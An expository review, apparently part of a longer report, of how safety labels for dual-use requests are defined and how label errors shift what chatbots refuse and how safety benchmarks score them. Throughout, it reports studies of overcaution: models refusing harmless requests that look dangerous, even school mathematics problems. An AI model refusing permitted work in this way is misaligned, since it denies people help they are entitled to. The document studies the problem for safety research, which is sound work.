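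Training has two stages. In the first, a model receives each request together with the relevant policy, reasons about it and writes an answer in one of three modes:

- **Direct answer:** full help with a harmless request.
- **Safe completion:** general guidance, without operational detail, when the policy restricts a subject but does not rule it out.
- **Refusal with redirection:** a polite refusal with a short reason and constructive alternatives.

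A second model, which is also given the policy, filters out unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the chatbot on the original requests with the remaining reasoning and answers, but leaves out the policy text so that the chatbot learns to apply the policy from memory.

The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and learns from a score for each. The score is

r = h × s

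where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation gets s = 0, and a minor or borderline one gets something in between. Helpfulness can be direct, by doing what the user asked, or indirect, by explaining a refusal well or offering a useful alternative. The following scores are invented.

| Response to a dual-use request | h | s | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
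| General overview | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The overview wins whether the user is a student or a criminal, so nobody has to decide which of them sent the request.

### What OpenAI's comparisons found

Yuan and colleagues compared two pairs of models. The models in the controlled pair resembled o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and differed from each other only in the type of safety training. The production pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differed in design, training data and general ability. Each model answered each of about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT traffic four times. About two thirds of the requests concerned illicit activity. A reasoning model graded safety, rated the helpfulness of safe responses from 1 to 4, and sorted the requests by intent.

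| Intent | Safe completion in the controlled pair | GPT-5 Thinking compared with o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | About as safe, slightly more helpful | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, slightly more helpful | Safer by 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | About as safe, more helpful by over 1 point | Safer by 10 percentage points, more helpful |

The controlled pair is better evidence for the method than GPT-5's lead, because GPT-5's other improvements could explain part of that lead. The helpfulness scale for malicious requests gives a bare refusal 1, a refusal with safety education 2 and a useful alternative 3. A method that rewards redirection will score higher almost by definition, which makes the large gain in helpfulness on these requests less impressive.

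The labels used for the table's rows are also disputable. Yuan and colleagues admit that intent is subjective and that their classifier leans conservative, so some of the results for malicious requests probably belong in the dual-use row.

A separate test used 620 requests related to biological risk, including some that looked dangerous but were harmless. In the controlled pair of models, the one trained with safe completion was as safe as the one trained to refuse, and about half a point more helpful. In the production pair, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

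People also compared the models' answers to 2,000 requests about illicit behaviour, with three to five reviewers for each comparison. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. GPT-5 Thinking beat o3 by similar margins, with 90% against 85% for safety and 56% against 32% for helpfulness.

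OpenAI deliberately did not show these reviewers its policy, so their ratings are good evidence that people like the responses but no evidence that people can apply the "meaningful facilitation" threshold consistently. Yuan and colleagues also do not report how often reviewers of the same response agreed, although they collected the ratings needed to calculate it.

### Disagreement over how much detail is too much

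Annotators who judge a response have less need to guess who is asking, but they can still disagree about how much detail is too much. Suppose the model in the invented example also tries a fuller overview, with h = 0.8. A grader who thinks the extra detail is harmless might give it s = 0.9, for a reward of 0.72, which is higher than the plain overview's 0.60. A grader who thinks the detail would help a criminal might give it s = 0.5, for a reward of only 0.40. The first grader's scores would train the model to include the detail, while the second's would train it to leave the detail out.

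This kind of disagreement can be easier to resolve, because a specialist can check whether a missing step is hard to find elsewhere. Asking several narrow questions may also help, as in the five-part framework for security requests. But developers still have to set the threshold in the policy. There is also little reason to expect people to judge responses more consistently overall, since the *WildGuard* annotators agreed no better on harm in responses than on harm in requests.

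Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, compared the two kinds of label. They took about 6,000 requests that were already labelled in four public datasets and gave them to seven small open models, which produced 41,944 usable request-response pairs. A model judge then decided whether each response complied with a malicious intent. The two labels matched on only 50.46% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.06.

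The low score comes mostly from the base rates. In the datasets, 53% of the requests were labelled malicious but only 3.7% of the responses were harmful, so the request and response labels could match on at most about 51% of pairs. The published figures also imply that about 97% of the harmful responses came from requests labelled malicious. The request labels therefore missed very little harm, but they also covered many requests that received safe responses.

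A safe response does not show that the request was mislabelled. Models often respond safely to a harmful request because they refuse it. If a developer stopped training its model to refuse such requests because most of them get safe responses, it might remove the refusals that made those responses safe.

The study is better evidence that response labels depend on the model. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the requests, but all seven did so for only 18. A developer can therefore reuse request labels with a new model, but has to collect new response labels.

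Two people also labelled 1,050 of the responses. They agreed on 92.6%, with a kappa of 0.66, but one marked 161 responses harmful and the other only 103. It follows that both marked the same 93 responses harmful, only 54% of the 171 that at least one of them did, even though both could read the finished text.

These results are only weak evidence about dual-use requests. For about 84% of the requests labelled malicious, the original label meant prompt injection, which is text that tries to override a model's instructions and need not ask for anything dangerous. This difference in meaning, which Mishra and colleagues mention, is another reason to expect the labels to diverge. Their question about responses also still depends on intent. To decide whether a response "complies with a malicious intent", an annotator first has to decide whether the user had one, which is unclear when the request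 is dual-use.

### Model graders that apply a written policy

A conventional safety classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples without access to the policy behind them. If the developer changes a clause, people or models have to produce new labels before the classifier can learn the change. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open models that each take a written policy and the content to be classified, then return a label with their reasoning. To change the labels, the developer edits the policy and runs the model again. The reasoning can also help the developer find the clause behind a surprising label, though OpenAI warns that it may contain invented content.

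The approach grew out of an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI often launches new products with a strict policy and adjusts it as the company learns more about the risks. Safety Reasoner is slow and expensive, so a small classifier first picks out content about subjects such as biology or self-harm for it to examine more closely.

OpenAI still relied on human judgment to train Safety Reasoner, rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. If those experts interpreted an ambiguous clause in one way, the model may have learned that interpretation, and a developer would not know this from reading the policy.

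OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which a model applied several policies to the same text and was counted as correct only if every label matched the reference. gpt-oss-safeguard-120b was correct on 46.3% of texts, Safety Reasoner on 52.2% and GPT-5 Thinking on 43.2%. Accuracy on each policy can be much higher than these scores. If there were ten policies and errors were independent, a model that was right 92.6% of the time on each would score 46.3%. With five policies, it would need only 85.7%. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies or say how often its experts agreed on the reference labels, so it is unclear how many of the failures involved contested items.

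OpenAI also reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers continue to use both methods. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) describes a classifier that needs no written policy when it runs, and compares it with six models that receive the paper's 14-category policy as text. The six include gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral AI's Shieldstral, a newer and much smaller model of the same type.

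Graders can still interpret the same policy differently. In stress tests of OpenAI's Model Spec, three models graded 5,000 responses. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged problems in 48.1% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and o3 in 35.5%, and any two models agreed on 68% to 77%. In one case, a user asked how a bank assesses loans, and the response gave a simplified example. Claude accepted it as educational, while o3 flagged it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. The researchers checked the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the rules, not from oversights.

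A developer that uses only one of these graders will get consistent labels but will not notice such a clause. Running two or three graders on a sample might reveal it, and people could then decide what the clause should mean.

### Different labels for verified users

The remaining remedy is to find out who is asking, so that one label no longer has to fit every user. The middle tier of BioTIER, which covers requests that should be answered only for verified scientists, requires such a system. Anthropic has experimented with this kind of access for some time, and previously let some users it had vetted by hand use models without its classifiers' restrictions.

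Anthropic applied the idea more broadly in two models it released in November 2026. *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, while Mythos is available only to vetted organisations through one programme for computer security and another for the life sciences. On a test of scientific work by AI agents, Mythos scored 75.3% and Fable 74.6%, a gap that Anthropic attributes to Fable's safeguards. The safeguards evidently had little effect on that score, but the test was not designed as a set of dual-use requests.

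Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three levels of access for security work with Mythos and some other Claude models.

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | Identity, description of the work, account security |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations, for up to 75 users | The above, plus evidence of professional security testing |
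| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Proof of authority to test such systems, and a review with the US government |

Much of the work under Defense Access is benign under Fable 5's public policy, so this level mainly spares defenders from wrongful blocks. Red Team Access changes the label. A request to write an exploit should be blocked when it comes from an anonymous Fable user and answered when it comes from an approved tester. Both labels are correct, so a dataset that omits the user's access level would appear to contradict itself. Some requests get the same label at every level, such as those for denial-of-service attacks or extortion and any with a stated malicious purpose, all of which Anthropic prohibits.

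OpenAI runs similar programmes. Its security programme gives selected defenders access to stronger capabilities. In the life sciences, OpenAI gives institutions more detailed answers on dual-use topics after vetting their biosafety, their security controls and what they intend to do.

Verification also makes some errors easier to identify. Anthropic warns approved users that Claude may still refuse work that their level allows. If Claude refuses to help an approved tester with an authorised test, that is over-refusal under Anthropic's policy.

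However, a check on a person or organisation does not establish the purpose of each request. In-house teams that apply for Red Team Access must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but an annotator reading a later message might not see that approval. Anthropic's investigators had the same problem in the five biology cases. Approved users can also misuse their access or lose control of their accounts, so Anthropic requires account security measures and normally keeps data to monitor for misuse.

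Another objection, raised in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), is that these programmes give AI companies a new kind of power over which defenders can use the most advanced tools. The requirements also favour established organisations. Independent researchers can apply only for Anthropic's lowest level, and OpenAI's life sciences programme is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. A student or a biologist without such an employer remains subject to the public policy, even if their work is legitimate.

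Developers therefore still need a default for users they have not verified, and for health requests, where knowing the user's identity helps little.

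## How label errors change what a model learns to refuse

Under any policy a developer adopts, some training labels will differ from the reference labels, and the model will learn from those too. Random errors that are equally common in both directions mostly make the data less informative. Errors that are more common in one direction, as a cautious annotator's errors on dual-use requests probably are, shift the boundary between answering and refusing. Simple formulas give the size of that shift, and experiments on safety data support parts of this account.

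### Three routes from a wrong label to a refusal

If annotators mark the question "Which cleaning products should never be mixed?" as harmful, even though the policy allows safety advice, the effect on the model depends on how the developer uses the label.

In supervised training, the developer pairs the question with a refusal, and each training step makes the model more likely to write that refusal. The effect spreads to similar questions. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, approximate the spread as

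ΔP(y | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

where x is the request used in training, y is the response paired with it, x′ is some other request, and K measures how far a training step on x also changes the model's output for x′. A question about storing bleach would probably pick up some of the refusal.

In preference training, annotators choose the better of two responses to the same request. An annotator who thinks a question about cleaning is harmful will choose a refusal over a useful answer, and training then favours refusals to similar questions.

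A safety classifier trained on a wrong label can repeat the error when a developer uses it to train another model. For example, if the classifier wrongly flags good answers about cleaning products, using it to filter training data removes those answers and leaves mostly refusals. If the developer uses the classifier's score as a reward, the model learns to produce whatever the classifier scores highly. Wrong labels can also enter a reward directly. Ferrao and colleagues trained one of their AIMS classifiers with a reward that multiplied several scores, one of which was zero whenever the classifier's label differed from the annotator's. When the annotator was wrong, the classifier therefore received no reward for the correct label, however well it had described the user's aim.

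### How far the boundary moves

Let q be the probability that a request is harmful under the policy, given everything the model can read in the text. Let a be the rate at which annotators label acceptable requests harmful, and b the rate at which they label harmful requests acceptable. The probability that the recorded label is "harmful" is then

q(1 − b) + (1 − q)a = a + q(1 − a − b)

The first term covers harmful requests that annotators label correctly, and the second covers acceptable ones that they label wrongly. *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020) starts from the same straight-line relationship. A classifier fitted to these labels estimates this quantity and not q itself. If it refuses whenever its estimate reaches 0.5, it refuses when

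q ≥ (0.5 − a) / (1 − a − b)

as long as a and b add up to less than 1.

| a: acceptable labelled harmful | b: harmful labelled acceptable | Refuses when q is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 0 (refuses everything) |

Equal error rates don't move the boundary, as *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) also derives, but they do narrow the range of the classifier's estimates. With both rates at 0.20, the estimates can only range from 0.20 to 0.80. If a developer wanted extra caution about pathogens and blocked every request with an estimated probability of harm above 0.10, it would block all of them, including plainly innocent ones.

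The derivation assumes plenty of data, a classifier that learns the label frequencies without memorising individual items, and error rates that depend only on whether a request is harmful. Real training only roughly meets these conditions, so the thresholds show the direction and approximate size of the shift.

### Why errors on dual-use requests do more damage

A low average error rate can hide a large shift in what a model learns to refuse. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 requests, 9,000 are obvious and 1,000 are dual-use, and half of each group is harmful. Annotators mislabel 1% of the obvious requests in each direction. On the dual-use requests, they label 30% of the acceptable ones harmful and 5% of the harmful ones acceptable.

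That makes 265 wrong labels, or 2.65% of the dataset, a rate most developers would be pleased with. Over the whole dataset, a is 0.039 and b is 0.014, which gives a threshold of 0.49. For the dual-use requests alone, the threshold is 0.31. A model that can recognise dual-use requests from their text will learn this stricter threshold for them.

Moving the threshold from 0.50 to 0.31 also matters more for dual-use requests, because they are the ones likely to have a q between those two figures. The model would wrongly refuse every dual-use request in that range. An obvious request has a q close to 0 or 1, so the model would treat it the same way under either threshold.

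*Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution* (2022) reports that with two labels and errors spread evenly over the data, the best possible classifier withstands error rates of up to half. When the errors cluster around the decision boundary, even a few can reduce accuracy. The paper covers classifiers in general and did not study refusals, but dual-use requests lie near the boundary under almost any safety policy.

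### What flipped preferences do

Preference training usually assumes that annotators choose response A over response B with probability

p = σ(r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)

where r is a hidden quality score, called the reward, and σ turns the difference into a probability. If annotators record the wrong choice at a rate ε, the data show A winning with probability

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p)

If the true preference for A is 90% and 20% of labels are flipped, the proportion of labels favoring A is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The reward difference is the logarithm of the odds, so it drops from ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05. The model still learns that A is better, but by less than half the original margin.

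How much this changes the finished model depends on a setting, usually written β, that keeps the model close to its starting point. In theory, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp((r<sub>A</sub> − r<sub>B</sub>)/β). Suppose the model initially gives the safe response 20% of the time and the unsafe one 80%. With β = 1, clean preferences raise the safe share to 69%, and the flipped ones only to 42%. With β = 0.1, a common choice, the safe share exceeds 99% in both cases. This may partly explain why preference training often copes with moderate random noise.

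Flipped preference labels could teach a model the wrong behavior if they were concentrated on one kind of request. For example, an average flip rate of 20% could come from a 5% rate on three quarters of the pairs and a 65% rate on the remaining quarter, made up of dual-use requests. In that quarter, a true 90% preference for the careful, useful answer over a refusal would appear in the data as 38%, so the model would learn to prefer the refusal.

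### What happens when researchers correct the labels

In the AIMS project, Ferrao and colleagues kept the requests, the training method and the models fixed and changed only the labels. The classifier's mean F1 on held-out data (on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.800 with the original WildGuardMix labels, 0.811 with the students' labels, and 0.822 when the students' descriptions of user intent were added.

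A gain of 0.011 is small for a change to 27.5% of the labels. This may be partly because the students relabeled about as many requests from safe to harmful as from harmful to safe. If the students were right and half the requests were harmful, a was about 0.25 and b about 0.30 in the original labels. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.56, which is close to 0.50.

The gain could also be partly chance, because the paper reports only one score for each set of labels. In another experiment, the team trained a classifier ten times on different samples of model-written comparisons, and the scores had a standard deviation of 0.010 to 0.013.

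Better labels did not eliminate errors on dual-use requests either. The team studied the mistakes of a classifier trained on the students' labels and intents, then checked whether any of three more elaborate training methods corrected them. About 30% of the mistakes remained under all three methods, and dual-use requests were prominent among them. In a few of the false alarms that the strongest method fixed, the original classifier and the improved one described the user's aim in nearly the same words but gave opposite labels, so the mistakes did not always come from misreading the user.

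Broader studies also report gains from cleaning. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility*, used an algorithm to look for errors in 11 sets of safety labels. It flagged 6.16% of labels on average, from about 2% in the cleanest set to 15.11% in Anthropic's harmlessness data. In one *BeaverTails* item, a user asks how to hack Amazon for free books and the model replies that there is no legal way to do it. The original label was unsafe, and the algorithm changed it to safe. Correcting the flagged labels improved classifiers built on BERT and GPT-2, two early language models. On general language tasks, *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) found errors in 6% to 21% of labels, and handling them improved fine-tuned models by up to 4%.

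Zhu and colleagues counted some corrections that no person had verified, and their method is least trustworthy on dual-use requests. It assumes that similar texts deserve the same label, so it flags a label that differs from those of similar texts. But two nearly identical requests for the same laboratory method can deserve different labels if only one mentions an intended victim.

### The Helpful and Harmless data

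The harmlessness data with the 15.11% come from Helpful and Harmless, a larger dataset that Anthropic released in 2022 and that many researchers have used for preference training. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset by hand and found a different problem. Crowdworkers for the harmless part had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies, then picked the more harmful of two replies without a definition of harm. The other reply became the preferred one.

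The auditors labelled about 4,200 of the 42,000 preferred replies. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were unhelpful, for example because they were nonsense or misunderstood the question, and 43.7% were harmful. Only one auditor judged each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain.

Most of these labels are correct in the strict sense, because the crowdworker did choose the less harmful of two harmful replies. But the auditors then followed a standard training recipe, which first teaches a model to imitate the preferred replies and then to favour them over the rejected ones. When both replies are harmful, the first step trains the model to imitate a harmful reply, even though the comparison was correct.

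Three small models with no previous safety training were trained once on the helpful part alone and once on the full dataset. They were then tested on XSTest, a public set of unsafe requests and safe requests that merely look dangerous.

| Model | Safe requests refused, helpful part only | Safe requests refused, full dataset | Unsafe requests refused, helpful part only | Unsafe requests refused, full dataset |
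|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% | 33.7% | 0.1% | 61.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.1% | 16.0% | 1.4% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 1.0% | 62.5% |

The full dataset taught the models to refuse, but not very selectively. The team counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", so some of the refusals they counted showed confusion rather than caution. The trained models often apologised for not understanding the question, much like the unhelpful replies in the data.

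The models also refused more often when requests contained particular words. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe requests about discrimination that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. Chehbouni and colleagues link this difference to how often such terms appear in each part of the dataset. When they removed every conversation whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, two of the three models refused fewer safe requests. All three also refused fewer unsafe ones, so the change was partly a general drop in refusals. A word such as "virus" could also trigger refusals if it appeared mostly in requests labelled harmful, but the audit did not test technical vocabulary.

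These results are mainly of historical interest, since both the data and the models are old. They also compare training with and without the harmless part, so they do not isolate the effect of wrong labels.

### Over-refusal from correct labels

Training on correctly labeled, plainly harmful requests can also cause over-refusal, as Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. A request for help making a fake customer testimonial contains harmless parts, such as "create a video" and "can you help me". The model learns to associate these parts, which the researchers call refusal triggers, with refusal as well.

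Researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each training request and keep the rest. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening it legally. A version of Llama 3 without safety training refused 3.6% of these cleaned requests. After training only on harmful requests paired with refusals, it refused all of the cleaned ones. When the researchers added ordinary instructions with helpful answers to the training data, it still refused 71.4%. Looser paraphrases triggered fewer refusals, down to 45.4% for the loosest.

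To fix this, the team trained on 248 of the cleaned requests, paired with helpful answers, in place of about 22,000 general instructions.

| Result for Llama 3 | Before training | Refusals plus general instructions | Refusals plus cleaned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests that look harmful (OR-Bench), refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| School mathematics problems, refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
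| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench), answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The remedy removed much of the over-refusal but made the model somewhat less safe. The loss of safety was greater when the team used reinforcement learning, where the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8.2% with general instructions to 25.3% with the cleaned ones. A model that refuses 96% of school mathematics problems is also far from anything a company would release. The experiment is good evidence that triggers exist, but it provides little evidence of how strong they are in commercial chatbots, whose developers use more varied data.

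Lu and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models learned to refuse over 90% of harmful requests, but refusals of harmless requests that looked harmful also rose, to above 20%. The two kinds of request remained highly similar throughout training by the researchers' measure, so each training step on one also affected how the model responded to the other.

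Even when the labels stay the same, the wording of refusals in the training data can change what a model refuses. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the same 256 safety requests with the same labels and changed only the responses. One version opened with a stock apology and then explained the danger, while the other gave only the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B answered 39% of safe XSTest requests when trained with the apology and 71% when trained without it. Removing the apology left its compliance with harmful requests at 2% in one test and raised it from 2% to 6% in another.

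A developer therefore cannot conclude from over-refusal alone that its labels are wrong. Wrong labels should still make over-refusal worse. A model can learn to refuse based on the harmless wording in a correctly labelled harmful request, and a harmless request mislabelled as harmful consists entirely of such wording. This is an inference, because these studies did not include deliberately mislabelled requests.

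### The missing experiment on dual-use labels

No published study appears to have directly tested how label errors on dual-use requests change what a model refuses. Such a test would take dual-use requests with expert reference labels, flip a known share of the labels, train a model on each version of the data, and count each model's refusals. A control run would flip the same number of labels on obvious requests.

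The closest study is *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which trained models to refuse harmful political requests. Refusal training alone cut unsafe behaviour on broader tests from 26.3% to 0.1%, but the same model's false refusals on XSTest rose from 2% to 74%. The project also built training data for the boundary between harmful and harmless requests, including 11,955 harmless requests that look dangerous. On held-out pairs of similar harmful and harmless requests, these data cut false refusals from 32.9% to 4.2%, but correct refusals also fell, from 91.9% to 87.7%.

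Correctly labelled requests near the boundary can thus greatly change a model's behaviour. Labelling errors there would presumably also have a large effect, in the opposite direction, but the study only added correct labels, so it cannot show how many errors that would take.

### Training methods that tolerate label errors

If a developer knows the error rates, it can correct for them during training. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) proposed two ways. One changes the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, so that random label errors cancel out on average. The other gives mistakes on each label a different weight. On artificial data with 40% of the labels corrupted, the methods still reached more than 88% accuracy.

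Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, applied the first idea to direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their corrected loss for a pair is

[(1 − ε)L − εL′] / (1 − 2ε)

where L is the ordinary loss for the recorded choice, L′ is the loss if the choice were reversed, and ε is the flip rate. Subtracting a share of L′ offsets the pairs that annotators got backwards, so the average over random flips equals the loss on clean data. The price is more data, by a factor of about 1 / (1 − 2ε)². That is 2.8 times as much at a 20% flip rate and 25 times as much at 40%.

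The researchers trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews and flipped 40% of the preferences. After 1,000 steps, ordinary DPO reached an average reward of 0.88, while the corrected version reached 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. On the Helpful and Harmless data, with an assumed flip rate of 10%, the corrected method improved Llama 2 7B's win rate over its starting point by 51.2%, compared with 45.8% for ordinary DPO. Those wins were against the dataset's own preferred replies, many of which are poor in the harmless part, so they are weak evidence of safety.

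Both corrections assume that label errors are random and occur at a known rate. Neither assumption holds for dual-use requests. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that when the rates are unknown, the labels usually do not contain enough information to recover the best decision rule. Changing the loss cannot supply the missing information, so the developer needs another source, such as expert labels for a sample.

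A modest sample of expert-reviewed requests may be enough to correct a safety classifier. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on gamma-ray astronomy, points out that when errors depend only on the true label, a classifier can still learn to rank items correctly from the faulty labels. Only the cutoff is wrong. If annotators mark 30% of acceptable requests as harmful (a = 0.30) and 5% of harmful requests as acceptable (b = 0.05), a request whose true probability of being harmful (q) is 0.50 gets an estimate of 0.625. Raising the cutoff from 0.50 to 0.625 therefore restores the intended boundary. Suppose experts review 200 acceptable dual-use requests and find that annotators had marked 60 of them harmful. The margin of error on a is then about six points, which places the right cutoff between roughly 0.60 and 0.66 if b is known. If error rates differ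 by subject, the developer would need a separate cutoff for each one. A chatbot has no such cutoff to adjust, so correcting it means retraining on better labels.

When annotators disagree about a request, one option is to train on a response that does not depend on the disputed label. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) pairs 15,000 alarming but harmless requests with answers that separate the safe reading of a request from the unsafe one, help fully with the first and warn about the second. The paper reports that training on these answers reduced unnecessary refusals without weakening safety overall. People checked only the requests in the test set, while models decided which training requests were harmless. If some of those decisions were wrong, the trained model learned to answer requests it should refuse, although an answer that withholds the dangerous part would limit the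 damage.

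## How label errors distort safety scores

Label errors in a test set change a model's score without changing the model, sometimes enough to rank an over-cautious model above one that follows the policy.

### How a test can punish the better model

Suppose a test labels a set of requests as ones that models should refuse, but the policy allows 10% of them. A model that follows the policy perfectly answers those requests and scores 90%, while a model that refuses everything scores 100%. An error rate of that size is plausible for borderline requests. When students relabelled the WildGuardMix requests that were hard to classify automatically, 12.3% of them changed from harmful to safe.

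For any other model, let H be the share of harmful requests it refuses and A the share of acceptable requests it refuses. If a share e<sub>1</sub> of the "should refuse" set is really acceptable, the model's refusal rate on that set, which is also its score, is

(1 − e<sub>1</sub>)H + e<sub>1</sub>A

A model can raise this score by refusing more acceptable requests. Errors in a "should answer" set work the other way. If a share e<sub>2</sub> of that set is really harmful, the model's refusal rate there is

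(1 − e<sub>2</sub>)A + e<sub>2</sub>H

and its score is 100% minus that rate. A perfect model scores 1 − e<sub>2</sub>, while one that answers everything scores 100%. Subtracting the second refusal rate from the first gives

(1 − e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>)(H − A)

so label errors shrink the gap between the two refusal rates by the factor 1 − e<sub>1</sub> − e<sub>2</sub>. The table uses e<sub>1</sub> = 10% and e<sub>2</sub> = 5%, which makes the factor 0.85.

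| Model | Harmful requests refused | Acceptable requests refused | Score on "should refuse" set | Score on "should answer" set | Measured gap in refusal rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 90.0% | 95.0% | 85.0 points |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0 points |
| X | 97% | 2% | 87.5% | 93.3% | 80.8 points |
| Y | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 57.3% | 46.8 points |

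Model X handles both kinds of request better than Model Y but scores two points lower on the "should refuse" set, so ranking them by that score alone puts them in the wrong order. The gap between a model's refusal rates on the two labelled sets still gives the correct ranking, because label errors shrink it by the same factor for every model.

These formulas assume that a model treats a mislabelled request like any other request of its true kind. That is doubtful for dual-use requests, because annotators mostly mislabel acceptable requests that look dangerous, and models tend to refuse those too, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did with the borderline requests in BioTIER. A model that misjudges the same requests as the annotators loses fewer points to label errors than a perfect model does, so even the gap between their scores can favour the less accurate model.

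Something close to the 10% example happened in a test of tax calculations. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public tests of whether models can apply written rules. In the tax test, the program that produced the reference answers did not follow an instruction to enter zero whenever a subtraction gave a negative number. In one case, the correct answer under that instruction was that the taxpayer owed $703, but the reference answer was a refund of $387. Fixing this step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers and narrowed the measured difference between models.

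Safety data contain similar mistakes. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tested a refusal detector on the harmless requests in JailbreakBench, a public safety test. Three of the detector's four apparent false alarms were explicit refusals that the dataset had labelled "no refusal".

### Accuracy ceilings

Disagreement among annotators also limits how well a model can score. Suppose 60% of the people a developer might hire would call a request harmful, and the test label comes from one of them at random. A model that answers "harmful" will match that label 60% of the time, and no other answer does better. Over a whole test, the highest accuracy a model can expect is

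average of max(p, 1 − p)

where p is the share of annotators who would call each request harmful. With 900 obvious requests on which 99% of annotators agree and 100 dual-use requests on which 60% do, the ceiling is 95.1% overall but only 60% on the dual-use requests. If the label comes from a majority of three annotators instead, the ceiling on the dual-use requests rises to 65%.

Estimates of the ceiling are also biased when they are based on few annotations, according to *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026). Three annotators can only split three to none or two to one, so on a request that divides people 60–40, their average majority is 76%. A developer who used that figure as the ceiling would set it 16 points too high.

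Identical items with conflicting labels set a firmer limit on a model's score. In PolicyGuardBench, which tests whether models can spot breaches of a written policy, Xiao and Cai found 60 groups of identical inputs with conflicting labels, involving 143 of the 11,545 test items. Any model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 of those labels, so it can score at most 99.5%. The true maximum is probably lower, because this count leaves out inconsistent labels on inputs that are similar but not identical.

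A model can still score above the ceiling by reproducing the annotators' errors. Suppose 35 of 1,000 labels are wrong, the rate for a majority of three annotators in the earlier voting example. A perfect model scores 96.5%. Another model makes ten mistakes of its own and repeats 20 of the annotators' 35 errors, perhaps because it learned from similar labels. It scores 97.5%, one point more than the perfect model, although it is wrong about 30 requests.

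As models improve, bad labels account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes, so small differences between leading models may mean nothing. In an audit of image-recognition tests, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found that 31% to 37% of the five most accurate models' errors were on images that its model judges flagged as mislabelled.

The ceiling that label errors place on scores matters less for weaker models. *TamilEOT* (2026), a study of when callers have finished speaking, estimated that its labels were 97.1% accurate overall, with 99.3% accuracy where two sources agreed and 93.5% where they did not. Its best model scored 86.1%, so label errors could explain only a small part of the gap between that score and 100%.

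### What OpenSafeIntent measures

OpenSafeIntent, published in July 2026, is one of the few tests built around dual-use requests. Uppaal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 turn harmful requests from a public dataset into neutral task descriptions, then write benign, dual-use and malicious versions of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked these versions. GPT-5.4 also paraphrased every dual-use request four times, so the 115 sets contain 805 requests. They cover seven kinds of harm, including hazardous substances, computer intrusion and fraud.

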